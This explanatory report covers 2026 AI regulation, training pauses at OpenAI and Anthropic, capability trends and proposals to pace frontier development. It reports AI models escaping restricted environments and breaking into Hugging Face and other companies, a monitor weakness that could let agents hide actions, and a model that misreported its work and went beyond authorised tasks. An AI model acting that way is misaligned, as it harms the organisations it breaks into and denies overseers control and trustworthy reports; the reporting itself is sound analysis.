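A separate chapter of the act covers general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Since August 2025, companies that put a new one on the European market have had to document how they built it, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the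 risks they find, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

A common rule of thumb shows how large a model that threshold catches. Training takes roughly six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations,

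which puts it just over the line. The American bills with a threshold of 10²⁶ start at ten times as much computing. The European rules thus reach further down, to models well below the frontier of 2026, but crossing the line brings duties and no ban. A company can train a model a hundred times larger if it meets them.

The act also exempts a good deal of research. It does not apply to models developed solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The second exemption does little for a company that plans to sell a general-purpose model, because the company will later have to document the training and show how it assessed the risks.

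In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, examine a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a serious risk remains, it can require the company to restrict the model in Europe, withdraw it or recall it. These powers are stronger than anything in the American accord, and a company with a large European business has to take them seriously when planning a model. But they work through access to the European market, so a developer in California that lost that access could keep training and sell elsewhere.

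At almost the same time, the EU loosened other parts of the act. It postponed the main obligations for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Businesses had complained that the technical standards they needed in order to comply weren't ready. The delay mostly helps firms that sell or use AI tools and makes little difference to those that train frontier models.

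### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The new Labour government repeated that intention when it set out its programme in the King's Speech that July, but it did not name a bill, and Parliament has not yet passed such a law.

Britain has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, by agreement with the developers. Its staff can warn a company about what they find, but they have no legal power to hold back a release or a training run. British data protection law applies to AI developers, as it did before Britain left the EU.

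### Did regulation put Europe behind?

Europe is well behind the United States in frontier models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. The count depends on what the compilers consider notable and weighs minor models the same as world-leading ones, but the gap between 40 and three is too large to depend on borderline cases. Many people in business and politics blame European regulation for the gap.

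The best evidence for their view is late product launches in Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information. Apple kept its main AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025, about five months after their American launch, and blamed the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms. Meta delayed the European launch of its AI assistant from summer 2024 to March 2025.

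Meta's case did involve training. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked the company to delay training its models on the public posts of adults in Europe, and Meta held off for nearly a year, until May 2025. But the regulator's concern was privacy, and Meta kept training on other data. It released Llama 3.1, its largest model at that point, the month after the request.

These delays inconvenienced European customers, and perhaps European start-ups that wanted to build on the newest tools. They explain little about why so few frontier models come from Europe, because the companies that had to wait were American and kept developing at home. The AI Act is also a poor explanation for the 2024 count, since its duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025. Defenders of the regulatory explanation can fairly answer that investors saw the act coming, and that Europe's strict data protection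 law had applied since 2018. A small company also feels the cost of lawyers and paperwork more than Google does.

Money is a more likely explanation. The *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain, one of Europe's larger markets. Frontier models are so expensive that a gap this large determines how many companies can try to build one. Much of the money buys compute, where the United States also has a large advantage over Europe.

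Energy prices and a divided market add to the problem. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, reported in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters for data centres that run day and night. He also wrote that national rules and separate financial systems still divide the European market, making it harder for a start-up to grow to the size of an American one. He counted heavy and inconsistent digital rules among the obstacles. In his account the causes reinforce each other, since a company that faces 27 sets of national authorities is also less attractive to investors.

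That makes it impossible to say exactly how much of the gap regulation caused. Regulation has probably hurt Europe somewhat, mostly through late products, legal costs and cautious investors. But Europe was short of capital before it had AI rules. Google bought DeepMind, then an independent London company, in 2014, four years before the data protection law applied and a decade before the AI Act.

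## Which AI companies have paused training, and why?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their training in 2026, citing safety. OpenAI paused training in the summer and again in September, each time after its models got out of a restricted environment. Anthropic had interrupted some of its training by early September and later moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. None of these pauses covered all of a company's research.

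| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | What went on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | To secure its research systems after a break-in by its models | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products |
| OpenAI, disclosed 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August; later status unclear | To collect more evidence that the model would behave as intended | Smaller runs that tested the safeguards |
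| Anthropic, by early September | Some training | Unclear | Break-ins by its own AI agents | Other training |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | To repair its defences after a research model reached the internet | Work on less advanced models; security tests |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To meet a higher standard of security and alignment | Smaller-scale research |
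| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model in research on stronger ones | 14 days per model | To limit recursive self-improvement | Use of the new model for safety and security work |

### OpenAI's summer pause

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models did this during a test and also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI responded by immediately stopping inference (running trained models) on its research computers wherever a model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code. Its staff then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely restart, according to OpenAI's August statement on pacing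 model development.

The pause affected reinforcement learning in particular because a model at that stage carries out tasks instead of only predicting text, so a very capable model may have tools and network connections before its training is finished. OpenAI considered reinforcement learning runs and its staff's use of frontier models its riskiest work.

The delay grew when OpenAI separately concluded on 7 August that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI was rewriting those rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Staff moved the suspended Astra jobs to better isolated systems, starting with safety research.

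Some of the burden is permanent. Automated monitors now watch all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as running the monitored models. Sam Altman said in September that the company also writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a run is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable (reported in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). OpenAI's training runs can therefore start late or stop midway without a public announcement.

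It is unclear whether OpenAI has started its largest planned training run, which was put on hold in August. The company announced in October that it had resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models, but press accounts of the announcement, including the one in The Straits Times, do not mention that run.

### The September halt

OpenAI's second halt was shorter but broader. In September, a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that should have prevented it. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal inference with its frontier models, and resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It also stopped evaluating its most capable models. Without internal inference, OpenAI's researchers could not use their best models to help with their work.

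During the pause, OpenAI moved training into offline environments and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training. OpenAI used its strongest models for these attacks, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, so the ban on internal use seems to have had an exception for security work.

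The security problem that OpenAI gave as its reason for pausing was real, whatever other motives it may have had, and outsiders can check some of the evidence. During the tests OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used on the web, and Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions and a public record of the flaw. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported in October that an earlier outside review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

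### Break-ins at other companies

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several such incidents at companies other than OpenAI. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. In early August, it emerged that Meta's model Muse had broken into another company during a security test. On 18 September, only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

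The list includes no pause in training at Meta or Google, though it is too brief to rule one out. If neither company paused, an incident of this kind does not by itself make a company stop, and the decision depends on its leaders. The amount of damage may also have mattered, since OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, while the other three companies reported only a handful of victims.

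### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's largest delay. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks because it wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend and respond to human oversight) than it had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes the passage in which Amodei rules out any safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, as the cause.

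The company has used the time to reassign dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and it is moving more than 100 others, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. It is also setting up highly restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues, but Amodei expects it to make up for only part of the lost time.

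Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its closest rival by three months and the whole delay carried over to the finished model, it would lose nearly half of its lead. If continued research made up two of the six weeks, the loss would fall to just under a third. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

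Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff may use the model for alignment, security and safety work, but not for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment, and he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The delay affects a model that does not yet exist, so customers will not notice it for some time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and pretraining of the next model should have begun that month.

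### Models held back from release

Both companies also withheld finished models in 2026. On 28 September, during its second halt, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not always accurately report what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

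OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 even though it wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, and handled complex jobs with less help, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. OpenAI treated the cancellation as separate from the training halt. It lost a product and perhaps some of the training behind it, but hoped to reuse the underlying model, which was the most expensive part, for later versions of GPT-6.

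Anthropic has held models back for longer. Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld Claude Mythos from general release between February and June, and had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result. In August, Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, known only as "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. Its staff were already using both Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for programming, work by AI agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

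By the end of November, Anthropic was holding back more of its new models, though accounts differ on how many. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software developer, describes a hold on only some newer models until the filters that detect misuse improve. The second description fits the releases of 9 November better, unless the hold began after them.

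The limited first release of GPT-5.6 in June does not belong with these decisions, because OpenAI agreed to it at the White House's request.

### The dispute over motives

Critics have offered other explanations for the pauses: publicity, Anthropic's share price, and the normal timing of training runs. Tech Trenches makes the fullest case, beginning with the fact that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough. Under the 14-day rule, the company decides what counts as safety research and what counts as research on stronger models, and Amodei's essay does not provide for anyone to check the wait.

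Anthropic's prospectus is nevertheless good evidence that the company did delay something. Anthropic had to file this document, which describes its business and risks for investors, before selling shares to the public. In the 26 October version, the company said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches accepts that some date moved.

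According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus attributed the delay to the need to protect the model's weights from theft, while Amodei's essay a month later put equal emphasis on alignment. A company that wants to prevent theft may fear that criminals or hostile states would misuse the model, but it may also want to protect its most valuable property, so the concern about theft doesn't by itself show that the company feared what AI might do.

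The timing has attracted the most suspicion. In June, Anthropic published a report warning that AI might be able to build its own successors within two years and calling on the leading labs to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had confidentially applied to sell shares only days earlier. The six-week delay was announced 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, in a sale that raised $81 billion. Tech Trenches argues that AI companies keep issuing warnings around the time of product launches and fundraising, but concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned this.

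The coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because in 2026 Anthropic launched a model or took a step towards its share sale in June, September, October and November. A warning at almost any time in the second half of the year would have fallen close to one of these events. The prospectus is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity. The company first disclosed the delay there, before the sale, among the risks to investors, and warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. A company trying to raise its share price would be unlikely to publicise a delay by listing it as a risk.

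The share price doesn't settle the matter either. The shares had fallen below the offer price of $83 the week before the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that they rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss, but nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the delay, because a stock index provider was adding Anthropic that same day and some funds had to buy the shares whatever Amodei wrote.

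Anthropic's normal training schedule is harder to rule out as an explanation for the pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one generation of models and now needed its time and chips for the later stages of their training. In that case, it would have started the next pretraining run in January anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception after so public a statement. Caution and scheduling could both be part of the explanation, since a lab that can use its chips for other work loses less by waiting and may find it easier to be cautious.

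This explanation fits OpenAI less well. It stopped reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release, and in September it stopped its own staff from using its best models, which no normal training schedule requires. But OpenAI had other reasons to act. Florida's attorney general had sued it in June, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on runaway AI agents the week after the September halt began. Fear of lawsuits and new laws may have influenced the company, as well as fear of its models. The two are hard to separate, because further break-ins would have made the legal trouble worse.

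Outside evaluators could settle some of these questions by confirming when a training run was due to start and what the chips did instead. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent experts work inside the company with access like an employee's, and METR spent August to October inside Anthropic. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the access has so far fallen short of the promise, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says it doesn't always do so.

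### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on security, as Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September halt had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They also complained that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

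These are the company's own estimates, and it has published no figure for lost revenue. The timing of a rival's release provides some independent support. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second halt began and ten days after Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. Within a week OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, shortly before a developer conference where it usually presents new products. Developers choosing a model that autumn could therefore use Anthropic's new model but not the one OpenAI had planned in response.

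Anthropic had kept going in August too, while OpenAI held back. An analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that if Anthropic alone declined to pause, it would most likely be the first to build AI that matches people at most mental work. By the time Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI had lost several weeks to its security problems. As another LessWrong commenter pointed out, Anthropic was proposing to wait roughly as long, so it risked less by pausing in November than it would have in the spring.

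## Did AI progress in the West slow down?

The public data show no slowdown. The best American models improved faster in the autumn of 2026 than in the two years before, according to the main index of AI capability. A review of Anthropic's internal data found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The pauses of 2026 may still have slowed progress somewhat, but they were too short for the effect to show up in the index, and the longest affects a model that does not exist yet.

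### How the index works

A single test is a poor measure of progress over several years, because once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a better one can hardly score higher. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, therefore combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with scored answers) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index launched with nearly 40 benchmarks. A statistical method estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, so Epoch AI can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

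The pace of progress at the frontier roughly doubled after the 2023 letter called for a pause, according to two analyses by Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures the pace by drawing a straight line through the models that held the record when they came out. The line has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated the speedup to around April 2024 and put the pace at about 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

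The tasks that models can complete have also kept getting longer. METR used to estimate that their length doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year.

### The records of 2026

Epoch fitted its line to records up to 9 June 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and the pauses began. Extending the line into the autumn gives a rough forecast of where the record would have gone if nothing had changed.

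| Record model | Released in 2026 | Score | Trend line at the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 156.2 | 157.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.6 | 158.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 169 | about 166 | about +3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | about 168 | about +6 |

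The last two scores come from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the index.

Progress looked slow only in the summer. No model beat Claude Fable 5 between 9 June and September, the longest wait for a new record since early 2025. OpenAI was holding back its Astra work for some of that time, so safety measures may well explain part of the wait. But by the end of September the record was above the trend line again, and Fable 5.2 added five points in about two months, a gain that would have taken more than four months at 14 points a year. Fable 5.2 arrived about five months ahead of the trend, at the very top of the range that, by Epoch's method, had a 90% chance of containing the next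 record.

Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence of a real difference. A six-point lead over the trend is stronger evidence, though two models are not many to base a new trend on.

Releases did not become less frequent either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Fable 5.1 in September, the same month as GPT-6 Astra, according to JDN's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. Around the start of October, Google began rolling out Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model related to the one it had just cancelled (both covered in Zvi's *AI #188*). About two weeks later, Google announced the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon, which customers could not yet use.

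All of the record holders are American, so a European slowdown would not show up in the record. The European company Mistral released Medium 3.5 in April 2026 with a score of 142.5, about what OpenAI's o1 had reached 16 months earlier. Mistral's Medium series had gained 7 points in the preceding year, half the pace of the frontier.

### Compute and investment

AI companies appear to be buying more computing power, whereas they would eventually buy less if they were winding down frontier development. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, compute is growing fivefold a year. Zvi reports in *AI #192* that Anthropic arranged $63 billion of debt in late October to pay for TPUs, Google's AI chips. The chips can also serve customers, so the purchase doesn't prove that Anthropic will train faster, but it makes it unlikely that the company plans a long retreat from the frontier.

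Growing compute also reduces the effect of a delay. If a lab's compute really grew fivefold a year, it would grow by about 20% in six weeks (5^(42/365) ≈ 1.2). A training run that started six weeks late could then be a fifth larger than planned, which might improve the finished model enough to make up for part of the delay.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Amodei's claim that AI had begun to speed up its own development now has some outside support. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its central finding, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3.

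The scores include three unreleased models. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October. It was therefore completing stronger models in the same months that it interrupted some training and its chief executive called for a slowdown. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos.

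METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If that is right, the company would be advancing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, rather than 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Staff mostly use the models as assistants. METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

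There are good reasons to treat the 80% as a guess. Before publishing the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". In informal polls, employees had estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

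The evidence that Anthropic's AI development accelerated is stronger than the evidence for how much. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free access to their models. It also contradicted Anthropic, its host, by judging that the company's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

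OpenAI's self-reported figures are more mixed. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks worth two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. Each researcher used the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). People still supplied most of the central ideas. Some of the rise in the success rate may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over, and a lab can run many more experiments without learning proportionally more.

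The effect on results looks smaller at OpenAI than at Anthropic. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's frontier has gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the ECI since August 2025, a period that includes both of its pauses. That is 17% above Epoch's figure of 14, although the two versions of the index may not be strictly comparable.

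OpenAI has also published a measure of pretraining alone. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tracks how well each model predicts a text it has not seen, in this case the company's internal code. If the model gave the correct token at position i a probability pᵢ, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and a lower number means better predictions. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token. At 0.76, or 47%, a later model began to produce major results in mathematics. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki describes "a steep acceleration in 2026", which he puts down mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in a smaller part to automation.

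Pachocki's figure seems hard to reconcile with METR's 80%, but the two describe different companies, and Pachocki's leaves out everything after pretraining, which is a large omission. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

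### What the pauses could have cost

Based on the trend, a pause's equivalent in index points is the yearly gain multiplied by the length of the pause in days and divided by 365. The last column uses twice that yearly gain, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic.

| Pause | Length | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September halt | 11 days | 0.4 | 0.8 |
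| OpenAI's summer pause in reinforcement learning | 14 days | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 42 days | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| The pause proposed in the 2023 letter | 6 months | 7 | 14 |

The conversion assumes that a company's progress stops completely and then resumes at the old rate. The actual loss of progress may be less, because smaller experiments continued throughout. It may also be greater, because delaying a model delays its use in building the next one, which matters more as AI does more of the research.

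Even taken at face value, a loss of six weeks' progress at the old rate equals only about a third of the step from GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2. It is also smaller than the normal scatter around the trend. The bottom of Epoch's 90% range for 12 November was about 3.5 points below the trend line, which is equal to three months of progress. The record would have had to fall roughly that far below the line before anyone could say with confidence that the trend had changed. The index is therefore good evidence against a long halt at the frontier, because a halt in June would have left the record at 162.5, but it can't show whether six weeks of progress were lost.

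A pause at one company does not necessarily delay the record, which is the best score from any lab. The record has passed from one lab to another 12 times since GPT-4, by Globaia's count. If Anthropic had held back Fable 5.2 for six weeks, until 21 December, OpenAI would still have released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, assuming it kept to its plans. Astra scored about the same as Fable, so the frontier would have been delayed by only eight days.

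Anthropic's pretraining delay cannot have affected any of the scores so far. It will affect the index only when the postponed model or a successor comes out, and by then the effect may be hard to detect. If Anthropic's best score rose by 28 points a year, it would go from 174 to 202 in twelve months without a delay and to about 199 with one. The old trend of 14 points a year would have led to 188. Outsiders could see that the company was 11 points above the old trend, but not that the delay had lowered its score by 3 points. Amodei had warned in September that under pacing "progress will still seem fast".

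A pretraining measure like OpenAI's could show the effect sooner if Anthropic published comparable scores for its models from before and after the delay. It has not, and Zvi suspects it could hardly do so before 14 December, when the legal restrictions on its public statements after the share sale end.

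## Who wants AI development slowed, and who objects?

The heads of the leading American labs now want frontier AI to advance more slowly, as long as their competitors slow down too. Senator Bernie Sanders, some campaigners and some prominent researchers want development stopped, at least until developers can show that the technology is safe. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he expects China to benefit from it. China's government objects mainly to American plans that combine a slowdown with limits on China's access to chips.

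### How Amodei changed his mind

Anthropic's Dario Amodei, now the best-known advocate of pacing, did not support the 2023 call for a pause. In September 2026 he wrote that a pause had made little sense then because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or hacking. Studying them to learn how to control a model with those abilities would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

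Other people who considered AI dangerous had different objections. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts a 2023 debate among them about a pause, for which the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month stop. One worry was that chips would keep improving during a pause, so labs would make one big jump when it ended instead of several small steps that they could test and correct. Another was that China would catch up if only America paused.

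The second worry was still central to Amodei's thinking in January 2026. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that slowing AI substantially was unworkable because authoritarian countries would continue anyway, and he hoped to gain time by denying them chips. He and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defended chip restrictions on those grounds in a joint discussion, summarised in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*.

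By June, Amodei wanted to go further than transparency laws, export controls and better data on jobs, which he wrote were not enough but had felt like all that was possible. Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws had convinced him that AI models were now tools of global strategic consequence. After faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in over the summer, he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also thought that researchers could now use extra time well, because current models had become worth studying. He wrote that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

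His view of China changed much less. In January, China was his reason for not slowing down. By September he thought the United States could slow down if it kept China behind.

### What pacing would involve

Amodei's September plan has three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each lab with access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine training methods as well as finished models. Banking offers a precedent, since some regulators place supervisors inside banks.
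2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

The second step needs government support because some such agreements could be illegal. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who also favours coordination, has mentioned antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree on. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei still wants companies to start on voluntary standards at once because laws take time.

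China would be a partner in the third step, but it would remain a rival throughout. Amodei wants the United States to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking machines, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs to copy its abilities. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

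In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and general pacing of frontier AI development. The speed limit is the most concrete. Anthropic itself waits 14 days before a new model may help build its successor. The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

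The comparison is apt because the rule would slow a lab relatively little at a pace of one or two big models a year, but a great deal in the situation Amodei fears, where models quickly build their successors. If models could one day build a successor in ten days, a lab could go through about 36 generations a year. With a 90-day wait, each generation would take 100 days, and the lab would complete fewer than four a year. If building a successor took nine months, the same wait would lengthen the cycle by a third at most, and by less if older models did useful work in the meantime.

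### The labs' employees and rival executives

Signatories of the July "Pacing the Frontier" petition asked for an international effort to build the means of slowing down, which is less than Amodei now wants. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both slowed down.

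*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an early count of the signatures. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn employee numbers. These are small minorities, but the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Elon Musk's xAI was absent. Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's long-term strategy, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with.

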